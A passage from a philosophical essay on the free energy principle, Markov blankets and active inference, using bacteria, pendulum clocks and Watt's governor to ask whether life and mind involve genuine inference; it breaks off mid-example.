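Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, would question whether Hutto and Myin can answer "no". Their argument concerns affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions that surroundings make possible. They borrow two examples from the vision scientist Stephen Palmer: a rotten log that looks fit to sit on, and a baseball that looks throwable but is glued to the table. Both perceptions are inaccurate, so they have accuracy conditions. Hutto and Myin hold that there is content wherever there are specified conditions of satisfaction, so by their own definition these perceptions have content.

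They conclude that the radical enactivist account of perception is unpersuasive as it stands, especially because it explains too little of what brains contribute. They consider autopoietic enactivism a promising account of where intentionality comes from, but leave open whether the simplest forms of intentionality have content.

The argument works well for people. Someone who reaches for the baseball can be surprised that it does not move, and can say how it looked. With a bacterium, we observe only the unsuccessful swimming, and a failed action does not by itself show that a false perception caused it.

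The best candidate for something like the detective's list in *E. coli* is its short memory. Schlicht and Starzak cite Peter Godfrey-Smith's description of one mechanism that registers present conditions and another that records those of a few moments ago. In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland exploited such a memory in the related bacterium *Salmonella* by suddenly mixing the cells into a stronger solution of an attractant. The new solution was equally strong everywhere, so no direction was better than any other, yet for a while the cells swam smoothly, as if they were climbing a gradient.

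The cells' memory was accurate, because the concentration had been lower a moment before. The only thing in them that could have been false was the signal that suppressed tumbling, if we take it to mean that conditions were better ahead. But that signal only keeps the cell swimming, and we can explain the swimming equally well by treating the signal as a switch.

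## Survival described as inference: the free energy principle, from 2006

Friston's free energy principle describes the switch that keeps *E. coli* swimming as part of an inference. On this description, the cell's internal states change as if they represented the probabilities of different conditions in the surrounding water, and its swimming tends to bring about the conditions represented as likely. Friston first developed the idea for brains.

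### From brains to anything that lasts

In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception is unconscious inference, in which the brain works out what is probably there from ambiguous signals. Predictive processing develops this proposal. In its usual version, higher levels of the brain predict the activity of lower levels, down to the sense organs, and the lower levels send back the prediction errors. The brain can reduce an error by changing the prediction or by moving the body so that the senses deliver what it predicted. For example, someone who expects to feel a cup in her hand can give up the expectation or close her fingers on the cup.

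In *A free energy principle for the brain* (2006), Friston, James Kilner and Lee Harrison explained both perception and action in terms of one quantity, variational free energy. Richard Feynman had introduced it to solve difficult integrals in quantum physics, and statisticians later used it to approximate Bayesian inference, the revision of probabilities in light of evidence. Variational free energy is a measure of probabilities, unlike the free energy of thermodynamics, which is energy available for work.

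The mathematics is not specific to neurons. A living organism keeps returning to a small range of states, so states outside that range are improbable for its kind. A body temperature of 37 °C is unsurprising in a human and 10 °C is very surprising, while a lizard's body temperatures have a different distribution. Averaged over a long time, surprise in this sense equals the entropy of the organism's states. Friston argued that a system that did nothing to limit this entropy would drift through more and more states until it ceased to exist. Since free energy is never smaller than surprise, keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low. In this account, keeping Ashby's essential variables within their limits means staying in states with high probability.

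Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, conceded that this argument, that systems must minimise free energy in order to exist, was somewhat tautological. He reversed it, claiming that "any system that exists will appear to minimize free energy". This claim covers far more than organisms, but it needs a definition of where a system ends.

### A boundary made of probabilities

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in the 1980s for use with networks of variables. A blanket $b$ separates internal states $\lambda$ from external states $\psi$ if, given the blanket, they are independent:

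$$p(\lambda, \psi \mid b) = p(\lambda \mid b)\,p(\psi \mid b)$$

For example, someone who knows whether the fourth domino in a row has fallen learns nothing more about the fifth by checking the first. The first may well have brought down the fifth, but only through the fourth. Likewise, the inside and outside of a system with a Markov blanket can affect each other strongly, as long as all the influence passes through the blanket.

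Friston divides the blanket into sensory states and active states. External states affect sensory states, which affect internal states, which affect active states, which affect external states. Internal states do not directly affect sensory states, nor do external states directly affect active states. In a cell, Friston treats the surface as sensory and the protein filaments beneath it as active. This division is an idealisation, since the water around a bacterium pushes back on its flagella.

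Friston says that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions among its molecules almost at once. A blanket requires that pattern to change slowly compared with the molecules' states. This requirement would exclude the flame, which has been a problem case for accounts of biological purpose since Jonas. But a cell also replaces the molecules of its membrane, so the two differ in how fast the replacement happens.

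The same test admits systems that do nothing to maintain themselves. Two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam affect each other only through the beam's tiny movements, so *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) counts the beam as a Markov blanket. Having a Markov blanket is different from maintaining oneself, because a flame needs its own activity to continue and still lacks a blanket, while a clock has one even though its brass lasts whether or not the clock runs.

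### Surprise and divergence

Suppose a cell's internal states encode a probability distribution $q(\psi)$ over the possible conditions outside. Friston and his colleagues call this distribution a belief, but they mean only that the internal states correspond to a set of probabilities. If $s$ is what the cell senses, its free energy is

$$F = -\ln p(s) + D\big[q(\psi)\,\|\,p(\psi \mid s)\big]$$

The first term is surprise. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoded belief and the true posterior, which is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives after the evidence. This divergence is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so free energy is never smaller than surprise.

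Take a cell whose medium is either rich or poor. Its generative model gives these a prior probability of 0.8 and 0.2. The cell senses nutrient with probability 0.9 in a rich medium and 0.2 in a poor one. At the moment it senses none. Under the model, the probability of this is

$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.24$$

so the surprise is $-\ln 0.24$, or 1.43 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the medium is rich has fallen from 0.8 to $0.08/0.24$, which is one third. If the cell's internal states still encode the prior, the divergence is

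$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{1/3} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{2/3} = 0.46$$

and the free energy is 1.89.

The cell can remove the divergence by revising its belief, which leaves a surprise of 1.43. Further revision can't lower the surprise, because the belief is already as good as the evidence allows. But the cell can also move, and if it then senses nutrient, which has a probability of 0.76 under the model, its surprise drops to 0.27.

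| What the cell does | Surprise | Divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses no nutrient and keeps its prior belief | 1.43 | 0.46 | 1.89 |
| Revises its belief | 1.43 | 0 | 1.43 |
| Moves and senses nutrient, with its belief now out of date | 0.27 | 1.34 | 1.62 |
| Revises its belief again | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

(Each number is rounded separately.) Movement by itself raises the free energy at first, because the cell arrives among nutrients still believing that the medium is probably poor. The free energy falls to 0.27 only when the cell revises that belief again.

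With two possible media, the cell could work out its surprise by simple addition. In a realistic environment, it would have to add up the contributions of a vast number of possible causes. Free energy avoids this sum because it depends only on the sensory states, the encoded belief and the generative model.

Free energy measures how well a belief fits the cell's model and evidence. This seems to show how far the belief is from the one the cell ought to have, which the correlation between a receptor signal and galactose could not, but a belief can fit perfectly and still be wrong about the medium. Suppose the cell is in a tube that contains only fucose, and its receptors respond as they would to galactose. The cell then revises its belief to a probability of 0.95 that the medium is rich, and its free energy falls to 0.27 even though there is nothing to eat. (Sensors of its energy metabolism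 would eventually add some surprise.) A different model, on which the signal means "galactose or fucose", would fit just as well.

### Friston's derivation

In the 2013 paper, Friston assumes a set of interacting variables that change partly by definite laws and partly through random fluctuations. He also assumes that the variables include a Markov blanket and that the system is ergodic. Roughly, a system is ergodic if the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed value over a long enough time, and one can treat that value as the probability of finding the system in that state.

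If these probabilities $p(x)$ stay the same, the lawful part of the motion must balance the scattering effect of the fluctuations. Friston uses a standard result about the form that this motion, or flow, must take:

$$f(x) = (\Gamma + R)\,\nabla \ln p(x)$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the strength of the fluctuations, and $\nabla \ln p(x)$ points in the direction where probability rises most steeply. The matrix $R$ adds a circulating motion that leaves probability unchanged. Friston compares the result to walking up a winding mountain path. On average, the system moves towards the states where it spends most of its time.

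A bead in a shallow dish of jostling liquid shows how little this requires. If the slope of the dish moves the bead towards the centre at a speed of $kx$ when it is at distance $x$, the probability of finding it there is proportional to $e^{-kx^2/2\Gamma}$. Multiplying the slope of the logarithm of this probability by $\Gamma$ gives $-kx$, the velocity caused by the slope of the dish. The bead moves towards the centre, where it is usually found, but this movement is also why it is usually found there.

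Because of the Markov blanket, internal and active states do not respond directly to external states, so their flow at a given point is an average over the possible external states. Friston shows that this average flow leads towards more probable combinations of internal, sensory and active states, which means it reduces the surprise of the system's own states.

Finally, he lets the internal states stand for a belief about the external states. If that belief equals the true posterior, the divergence is zero and free energy equals surprise, so motion that reduces one also reduces the other. The conclusion depends on interpreting the internal states as encoding beliefs. Under that interpretation, one can describe their motion as a descent on free energy, and they "will appear" to perform Bayesian inference. Because the derivation sets the encoded belief equal to the posterior, a system that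 infers by this definition never infers badly. The derivation therefore cannot account for the 0.46 nats by which the cell's belief was out of date.

### The primordial soup

Friston added a simulation to show that suitable blankets can form on their own. His "primordial soup" contains 128 subsystems, which one can picture as large molecules. Each has a position, a velocity and three further variables that represent its chemical or electrical condition and fluctuate chaotically. Subsystems within a certain distance affect one another's condition. They repel one another strongly at close range, but those whose conditions are in step also attract one another more weakly. Friction slows their movement, and a force pulls them all towards the centre. Friston picked a third of them at random and prevented them from influencing the condition of others.

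Most settings produced a restless cluster after about 1,000 seconds of simulated time. After 2,048 seconds, Friston looked at which subsystems had come close enough to interact during the last 256 seconds. He defined the eight most densely interconnected ones as internal and worked out their Markov blanket. The internal subsystems lay close together, surrounded by the blanket, where the active subsystems supported the sensory ones. The subsystems that could not influence others had moved to the edge of the soup.

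To test for inference, he checked whether the chemical activity of the internal subsystems predicted the movements of the 82 external ones. As a control, he ran the external movements backwards, which should destroy any real connection. Five external subsystems gave a stronger result than the best of the 82 controls. That would happen by chance about once in 2,000 trials. The most predictable subsystem was the furthest from the internal group.

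This is good evidence of a statistical connection across the blanket. As Friston acknowledged, it does not show the direction of influence, since internal activity might be causing the distant movements. A correlation also does not provide a standard of correctness, whatever its significance level.

He also damaged the soup by stopping the active, sensory or internal subsystems from affecting their neighbours' condition, though they could still push and pull one another physically. Without damage, the internal group and its blanket kept their arrangement for another 512 seconds, but after each kind of damage the structure fell apart. The arrangement therefore depends on continuing activity, unlike a crystal's. This is partly a result of the rules, because subsystems attract one another only while their conditions are synchronised, and the damage disrupts the influence that synchronises them.

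### What follows about self-preservation

Friston called these results evidence of autopoiesis, but his definition is weaker than Maturana and Varela's. He counts a system as autopoietic because its active states "will appear to maintain the structural and functional integrity" of its internal states and blanket. Maturana and Varela required a network that produces its own components. In the soup, nothing produces the subsystems, and they never wear out. The 1974 computer model came closer to meeting the requirement, since its catalyst made new links to replace those that decayed.

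The word "appear" also limits the claim about self-preservation. Near the end of the paper, Friston writes that the resulting "homoeostasis is as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests". He means that a system that keeps returning to the same states will look as if it is trying to, whether or not it does anything we would call trying. He also grants that real organisms are ergodic only for a time. Later critics attacked the assumption of ergodicity.

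He also did not think that a Markov blanket alone distinguishes living things. He suggested that the universe probably contains uncountably many Markov blankets, since an animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, and each organ's encloses those of its cells. He conjectured that the lifelike blankets are those with low entropy, but noted that a petrified stone also has low entropy and does not act on its surroundings.

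A later paper, *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, reserves the term "autopoietic organisation" for systems with mechanisms that generate, maintain and repair their blankets. A bacterium has such mechanisms, but two clocks connected by a beam do not, because neither would repair the beam. This stricter requirement is sensible, but it comes from biology rather than from the derivation, which requires only that a blanket exist.

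### Goals as expected states

In active inference, a system's generative model gives a high probability to some sensory states, and acting to reduce surprise tends to bring those states about. The system has no separate list of rewards or desires. For a human, one such state is a blood temperature of about 37 °C. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* describes staying alive as continually producing sensory evidence of one's own existence, or "self-evidencing".

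The result of the worked example depends heavily on the model. If the prior probability of a rich medium is 0.2 instead of 0.8, the cell's surprise is 0.42 nats when it senses no nutrient and 1.08 nats when it senses nutrient. By the same mathematics, the cell would now reduce its surprise by moving away from food.

An obvious objection, the "dark-room problem", is that a creature that wanted only to avoid surprise should apparently find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual answer, given by Friston and his colleagues, is that surprise is relative to the creature's model. An animal whose model makes eating and moving about probable would find the dark room more and more surprising as it got hungry.

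In Anscombe's terms, such an expectation has the form of the detective's list but is used like the shopper's. It is a probability that the world is a certain way, but when the evidence doesn't match, the animal changes the world. This is a simple account of how something belief-like can function as a goal. It leaves open why the model gives one state a higher probability than another. Evolution or learning may have set that preference, in which case the norm comes from the organism's history, or a programmer may have specified it.

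### Clocks and creatures that look ahead

In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens noticed that pendulum clocks sharing a support gradually synchronize. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that the free energy principle applies to these clocks. Once the pendulums are synchronized, the state of one predicts the state of the other, so one can describe each as inferring what the other is doing. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this "mere active inference" and deny that it makes the clocks autonomous, because a pendulum cannot change how it relates to its surroundings.

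Adaptive active inference also requires the system to select among actions according to the free energy it expects after each, so its generative model must cover future states and how they depend on its actions. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this temporal depth. Their example is an animal that cannot swim, standing on a riverbank. It must act on the probable result of jumping in before it has any sensory evidence of drowning. If curious animals drown and cautious ones survive, the survivors' descendants will inherit, through natural selection, the expectation that creatures like them are not found in water.

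Temporal depth comes in degrees, and on this proposal so does autonomy. A system whose model reaches further ahead can choose better among the possible outcomes of its actions. If having a purpose means acting for the sake of an outcome, purposiveness should also increase with temporal depth, from none in the clocks to a great deal in people who save for retirement. Kirchhoff and colleagues add that the ultimate aim of foresight is a world so predictable that foresight is unnecessary. A sea squirt reaches this state when it attaches itself to a suitable spot and digests its own brain.

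The proposal distinguishes a planning animal from a pendulum, but it handles bacteria less well. Kirchhoff and colleagues identify adaptive active inference with sense-making, which Thompson and Di Paolo attribute to bacteria. Di Paolo's adaptivity requires only that a cell respond differently when its energy store is rising and when it is falling, and a cell can do this without predicting anything. *Born to act* argues that bacteria cannot defer an action, because signals from their receptors pass directly to the motor. It contrasts merely reflexive active inference with planning. By the standard of temporal depth, bacteria therefore seem closer to the pendulum than to the planning animal.

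A chess program raises the opposite difficulty, because it looks many moves ahead but its existence does not depend on winning. Temporal depth may well measure how flexibly a system pursues a goal without showing that the goal is its own. *The Problem of Meaning* tries to connect temporal depth with having goals of one's own by modelling an autonomous system as a network of processes, each with a Markov blanket, that keep one another in the states each needs to remain viable. This reintroduces operational closure and precariousness, but Nave denies that Markov blankets can model metabolic self-production.

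### A bacterium that learns to climb

Choosing actions by their expected free energy has a further consequence, which Alexander Tschantz, Anil Seth and Christopher Buckley tested. The quantity has two parts:

$$\text{expected free energy} \approx -(\text{expected information gain}) - (\text{expected fit with preferences})$$

An action therefore scores well if it is likely to produce preferred observations or to teach the system something. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, simulated a bacterium that can run forward or tumble to face a random new direction. It senses only whether the nutrient concentration rises or falls in the direction it is facing. Its model gives rising concentrations a higher probability, which makes them its preferred observation. It starts with random assumptions about the effects of running and tumbling,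 and has to learn the real ones.

Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning: by full expected free energy, by fit with preferences alone, by information gain alone, and at random. They then placed each bacterium 400 units from the nutrient source and gave it 1,000 steps to get there, with no further learning. During this test, all the bacteria chose their actions by expected free energy, so any difference in performance came from their learned models. The results for each method and length of training were averaged over 300 learned models.

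Bacteria that trained with the full quantity needed less training than the others to get close to the source. Those that pursued only their preferences hardly improved with training. After 4,000 learning steps, 36 per cent of them failed to get 50 units nearer to the source, while none in the other three groups failed. Extending the training to 10,000 steps made no difference.

Pursuing a goal can make it harder to reach, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the model encodes the bacterium's preference for a rising concentration as a probability of 0.8, and the bacterium is facing up the gradient. Running would keep the concentration rising nine times out of ten, and tumbling would do so half the time. The expected fit with its preferences would be −0.36 for running and −0.92 for tumbling, so it should run. But if it falsely assumes at the start that running works only four times in ten,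 it scores running at −1.05 and tumbles. Since it never runs, it never finds out that it was wrong. It would run if running also promised at least 0.14 nats more information than tumbling. Tschantz and colleagues found this pattern in a failed bacterium that tumbled continually. When they gave another bacterium a similarly bad model and let it value information, it tumbled for about 900 steps, by which time it had little left to learn from tumbling. It then tried running and learned that it worked.

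The most successful bacteria were those that trained with the full quantity, though their models were accurate mainly about running up a gradient. Those that trained at random or for information alone learned more about the environment as a whole, including what happens when a bacterium runs away from food. The preference for rising concentrations is itself a misrepresentation in a sense, since concentrations don't rise especially often until the bacterium acts to make them rise.

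Tschantz and colleagues do not present the simulation as a realistic account of *E. coli*, and it has very little temporal depth because it looks only one step ahead. It shows that an expected state can guide both action and learning, and that curiosity can protect a system from bad assumptions. But the researchers set the goal themselves. When they reversed the preference, the bacteria that took preferences into account while learning mostly practised running *down* the gradient. Nothing else in the simulation changed, because the bacterium has no metabolism and cannot starve. In Egbert's protocell, by contrast, the reactions that kept the cell going also steered it.

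### The crooked scientist

Friston's principle has attracted philosophers with opposite views of the mind. Jakob Hohwy, in *The Predictive Mind* (2013), likened the brain to a scientist shut inside the skull, testing hypotheses about a world accessible only through the senses. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, argue that the free energy principle suits enactivism much better.

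Part of Bruineberg and colleagues' argument follows from the formula for free energy. Revising a belief can reduce only the divergence, while reducing the surprise itself takes action. A person with a temperature of 39.8 °C who merely came to expect it would not live long. She needs to do something about it, such as see a doctor. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that an organism mainly has to work out what to do, and that finding out how things are matters only so far as it helps with that. They say that if the brain is a scientist, it is a crooked one that has settled in advance on the theory that it is alive and manipulates the experiment until the results agree.

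Bruineberg and colleagues also deny that the soup and the clocks involve inference in the usual sense, which relates one representation to another. Each clock adjusts to the other, so we could equally well call either one the model, and synchronisation explains everything the clocks do. They therefore take an animal's generative model to be a set of bodily skills and states of readiness that guide how it interacts with its surroundings. They leave open whether some kinds of thinking also need internal representations.

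Bruineberg and colleagues think an animal tends towards an "optimal grip" on its situation. When it is hungry, it is drawn to eat an apple, and when it is cold, it is drawn to wrap up in a blanket. On this view, free energy measures how badly the animal's internal dynamics fit those of its environment, and the animal acts to reduce the misfit because it cares about its grip. They think this explains where goals come from, whereas Hohwy has to assume them.

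The argument about action is right, and it applies to brains as much as to bacteria. The claim about caring is harder to accept. The clocks also reduce a misfit between their dynamics, and Bruineberg and colleagues do not think that clocks care. If an animal cares, the difference must come from something besides reducing free energy. They attribute this difference to how a living thing maintains and produces itself, so, like Jonas and Varela, they infer concern from self-maintenance.

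One of their distinctions does make the account of goals more precise. They separate the distribution of states that an organism's body requires from the distribution that its internal states encode. If an organism regulates its temperature to 38 °C but its enzymes work best at 37 °C, it will keep meeting its own expectations and be worse off for it. Its viability therefore depends on what its body requires, which can differ from what it expects.

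### An improvement on autopoiesis?

Kirchhoff (2018), in *Autopoiesis, free energy, and the life-mind continuity thesis*, claims that the free energy principle gives a better account of how life and mind are continuous than the classical theory of autopoiesis does. He also claims that the principle agrees with more recent enactivism on several central issues, so the two could work together.

The case for the first claim is good where autopoiesis was weakest. Autopoiesis is all-or-nothing, so Di Paolo had to add adaptivity to it, whereas the free energy principle starts from surprise, which comes in degrees. The principle also suggests an answer to what Varela called an "intriguing paradox", that an organism has to separate itself from its environment while remaining coupled to it. Kirchhoff and colleagues point out that a Markov blanket does both, because it makes inside and outside conditionally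 independent and all influence between them passes through it.

But they go too far when they treat operational closure as the presence of a Markov blanket and write that any system with one "will embody recurrent processes of autopoietic self-generation". The pendulums in their own example have a Markov blanket but don't generate any part of themselves. The conditional independence that defines a Markov blanket doesn't require processes to enable one another or to run down alone, as closure in Di Paolo's sense does.

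The second claim is therefore easier to defend. Enactivists can use free energy to describe how well an organism stays within its limits, and the theory of closure to explain why it has those limits. The free energy principle cannot explain those limits itself, since it would apply just as well to a soup of indestructible balls.

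## Whether the inference belongs to the system or to its description

Kirchhoff and Froese, who support the free energy principle, argued in 2017 that if minimising free energy were enough to have a mind, pendulum clocks would have minds. They point out that Friston's argument applies to anything that continues to exist. So either everything that exists has a mind, or everything is alive as well, or organisms share free energy minimisation with many lifeless things. They choose the last option, on which minimising free energy is necessary for life and mind but not sufficient.

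The principle's other assumptions do not supply what is missing. Ergodicity is too easy to satisfy. Even repeated tosses of a fair coin are ergodic, since the share of heads settles at one half. On Friston's account, requiring a Markov blanket excludes the candle flame but not the clocks.

Bruineberg and colleagues argued that synchronisation explains the clocks without any inference. Kirchhoff and Froese take no side on this, because Friston treats the two descriptions as compatible. Even if they are, the inferential one seems to add nothing here. Suppose two synchronised pendulums swing in opposite directions and someone catches one of them. The other keeps swinging, because its own clockwork drives it. On the inferential description, it now has a false belief about its neighbour. But the clockwork alone is enough to predict that it will keep swinging, and attributing a false belief to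 it doesn't help us predict anything else.

Kirchhoff and Froese first try to narrow the principle with Hutto and Myin's requirement of a selection history. A thermometer has no such history, but neither did the first cell. When that cell divided and some of its descendants died, the survivors may have been physically no different from the others, and it would be odd if only the survivors had minds. Kirchhoff and Froese therefore start from self-production, which gives a cell limits that no designer chose. Like Di Paolo, they accept that self-production alone does not distinguish better from worse, and they add that the mechanisms that do so probably needed a history of selection to develop.

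This does exclude the clocks, but the enactivists supplied the restriction. The free energy principle itself applies to both sides of the line.

### The pebble

Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, tried to express the restriction in the principle's own terms. They begin with a pebble. Its surface molecules can count as sensory states, because outside pressure and temperature act on them. The molecules just beneath can count as active states, and the rest as internal states. The pebble also affects its surroundings by giving off heat and diverting the water around it. The sensory and active states form a blanket, so one can describe the pebble as minimising free energy, and therefore as performing Bayesian inference.

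Having active states therefore does not distinguish organisms from pebbles. Van Es and Kirchhoff also consider "information length", roughly a measure of how much a system's internal states vary. A pebble has very little, but a shingle beach contains many pebbles that respond differently to heat and waves, so a large enough beach might have as much as a bacterium.

Another candidate is the non-equilibrium steady state, in which a system keeps the same probabilities only because energy or matter flows through it. A pebble fails this test because it needs no such flow to remain a pebble. Recent versions of the principle assume such a steady state, so strictly they should not apply to a pebble, which weakens the example more than van Es and Kirchhoff allow. Some other lifeless systems do pass the test, such as the currents in a pan of heated water, and these would illustrate the worry better.

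Their own filter is autonomy, meaning operational closure with precariousness. It excludes a pebble in a river because the ions in the pebble's minerals hold one another in place without needing energy to keep doing so. This mutual support is like that of the live cells in a Game of Life block, which keep one another alive. The river wears the pebble down by knocking it against other stones, and because the wear does nothing for the river, these processes do not form a loop. But they all act on the pebble from outside, so the missing loop is not what excludes it.

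Van Es and Kirchhoff then try to describe autonomy in terms of Markov blankets. They treat each process in a cell as having its own blanket, with a larger blanket around the whole network. But a beach of pebbles also fits that description. Adding that the processes are tightly coupled would not capture how one process enables another, because coupling runs in both directions and can be harmful, whereas enabling can run in only one direction.

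Precariousness causes a different problem. If a process stops, the processes it supported receive very improbable inputs. If such inputs push a process out of its viable range, any single failure brings down the whole network. But real cells often survive the loss of one process because others compensate. Van Es and Kirchhoff conclude that the principle can emulate a limited version of autonomy, and hope simulations will improve it.

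### A governor that expects things

James Watt's steam engine governor is the standard example of a machine that works without representations. As *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes it, the engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls attached. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that nothing in this machine represents anything. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed and calculate a correction, whereas the governor's parts just push on one another.

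Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, wrote an active inference model of the Watt governor. They gave the governor a generative model of the steam engine and described the governor's workings as perception and action that reduce prediction error.

A stripped-down governor shows how such a description works. Let $s$ be the number of revolutions per minute by which the engine exceeds its set speed. Let $m$ be the height of the arms above their usual position, and $v$ the opening of the valve compared with its usual opening. Spin lifts the arms and their weight pulls them down, so that, in suitable units,

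$$\frac{dm}{dt} = s - 2m$$

and the arms settle at half of $s$. The linkage closes the valve by one unit for each unit the arms rise, so $v = -m$. Each unit of closing slows the engine by 1 rpm. If a lighter load would make the engine run 10 rpm too fast, the governor brings the excess down to 6.7 rpm, with the arms at 3.3 and the valve at −3.3.

This is the whole mechanism. To redescribe it as inference, treat $m$ as the governor's estimate of $s$. Suppose its generative model expects the engine to run at about the set speed and the valve to be open by about the usual amount. With bell-shaped probabilities of equal width, and leaving out constants, the free energy is

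$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(s-m)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$$

Steepest descent on the free energy changes $m$ at the rate $(s-m)-m = s-2m$, which is exactly how the arms move. Opening the valve raises $s$ one for one, so steepest descent changes $v$ at the rate $-(s-m)-v$. With $v=-m$, this equals $-(s-2m)$, which is exactly how the linkage moves the valve. So the arms and the valve both descend the free energy, which falls from 50 when the disturbance begins to 16.7 when the engine settles.

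But another description fits the same movements equally well. We can treat twice the arm height as the estimate and drop both expectations, so that the free energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-2m)^2$. If the estimate descends this quantity at twice the original rate and the valve at the original rate, every part moves as before.

| | Model that expects the set speed | Model with no expectations |
|---|---|---|
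| Actual excess speed once settled | 6.7 rpm | 6.7 rpm |
| Governor's estimate of the excess | 3.3 rpm | 6.7 rpm |
| Remaining free energy | 16.7 | 0 |
| Is the set speed among its expectations? | Yes | No |

Both descriptions fit the same machine. In one, the governor underestimates the engine's speed because it expects the engine to run at the right speed. In the other, it estimates the speed correctly and has no expectation that could serve as a goal. As with the thermostat, there is still a fact about what the loop regulates, but the governor's movements do not determine what it believes.

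A model like this shows that a system can move exactly as if it were minimising prediction error without containing anything van Gelder would call a representation, but it leaves open whether brains contain any. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the generative model is an implicit description for an observer. They also think nearly any system can be described this way, so describing a brain this way explains little by itself, though the mathematics remains useful for building models.

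One could instead accept that the governor represents the speed. William Bechtel argued in 1998 that the arms stand in for the speed because the valve uses their position that way. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* suggests that people resist this mainly because the parts act on one another by force. That alone would be a poor reason to deny representation, because neurons also affect one another physically. A better reason is that the arms are wrong under one of the two descriptions and right under the other.

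### Two kinds of blanket

Pearl's original Markov blankets were sets of variables in diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. The blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Suppose an open window and an air conditioner both affect the temperature of Ann's room, and Ann puts on a jumper if the room is cold or she has a fever. The blanket of the room's temperature then consists of the window, the air conditioner, the jumper and the fever. The fever is included because the jumper is weaker evidence of a cold room if Ann has a fever.

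Ann's fever is not part of the room's boundary. The blanket also depends on what the diagram includes, and would grow if someone added a draughty chimney to it. Van Es and Kirchhoff use a similar room to illustrate blankets, with the air conditioner as the blanket between the cold and the window. This works only while the air conditioner is on full, because when it is off, a cold room is good evidence of an open window.

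Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, call blankets of this kind Pearl blankets and contrast them with Friston blankets, which are supposed to be real boundaries between an agent and its environment. A scientist can use a Pearl blanket to draw inferences *with* a model. The stronger claim is that there is inference *within* the model, meaning that the part inside the blanket itself infers what lies outside. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not justify this claim, which needs further philosophical premises.

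The journal printed the article with 35 commentaries, some of which went further. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) holds that even if we accept Friston blankets, they cannot do what defenders of the principle want them to do. Facchin's commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, adds that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind is confined to the head.

Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, defend the realist use of Markov blankets. They appeal to a form of structural realism, on which a successful model gets the structure of the world right even if it gets little else right. If the best model of a cell needs a blanket, that is some reason to think the cell has a boundary of that shape. They can therefore answer the complaint that blankets are only mathematics, since physics routinely describes real structures with mathematics. But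 this argument supports only the claim that the cell has a boundary, not the claim that it performs inference, because the best model of two coupled clocks may also need a blanket.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz replied differently in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022). They think Watt's governor *is* a model of its environment from an observer's point of view, whereas a brain may *have* one. Friston, by contrast, had said that an organism is a model of its world and does not have one. Seth and colleagues propose a test: it is reasonable to hold that a system has a model if this hypothesis leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it.

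The governor fails the test because its equation of motion already predicts everything it does. Brains may well pass it. For example, when a tone is left out of a regular series, the auditory system can respond at the moment the tone was due. The theory that the brain predicts its input gives researchers a reason to look for this response. The test doesn't depend on whether a system is alive, so a machine that predicted its input could also pass.

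*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the blanket inside a system's own model. To learn from its actions, an agent must distinguish what it did from what merely happened, so it needs to represent where it ends. A sailor who sees the horizon tilt, for example, needs to know whether the boat rolled or she moved her head. On this view, a blanket is a boundary that certain agents represent themselves as having, and a governor does not need one.

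### When the mathematics applies

The critics discussed so far accept that a system can be described in terms of free energy, and ask what that description means. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai questioned whether a system can be described this way. They found that different papers give "Markov blanket" non-equivalent definitions. They also gave counterexamples to the central result of Friston's 2013 paper as he stated it. His derivation rewrites the equations of motion in a way that requires assumptions he did not mention.

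Even where the result holds, the encoded belief always equals the true posterior, and Biehl and colleagues concluded that the derivation does not justify calling the process inference.

Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021). They discussed the circulating part of the flow, which can connect sets of variables that the argument needs to keep apart, and they distinguished exact from approximate Bayesian inference. They repaired the argument by stating more carefully which systems it covers. This is a reasonable way to defend a theorem, but it means giving up the claim that anything that exists will appear to infer.

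Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley then asked how many systems are left. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022) examines linear systems with random fluctuations, which are about the simplest there are. One might expect a blanket wherever the inside and outside affect each other only through a boundary, but that is not enough. Suppose an outside quantity $e$ pushes a boundary quantity $b$, which pushes an inside quantity $i$:

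$$\frac{de}{dt} = -e + \text{noise} \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = e - b + \text{noise} \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = b - i + \text{noise}$$

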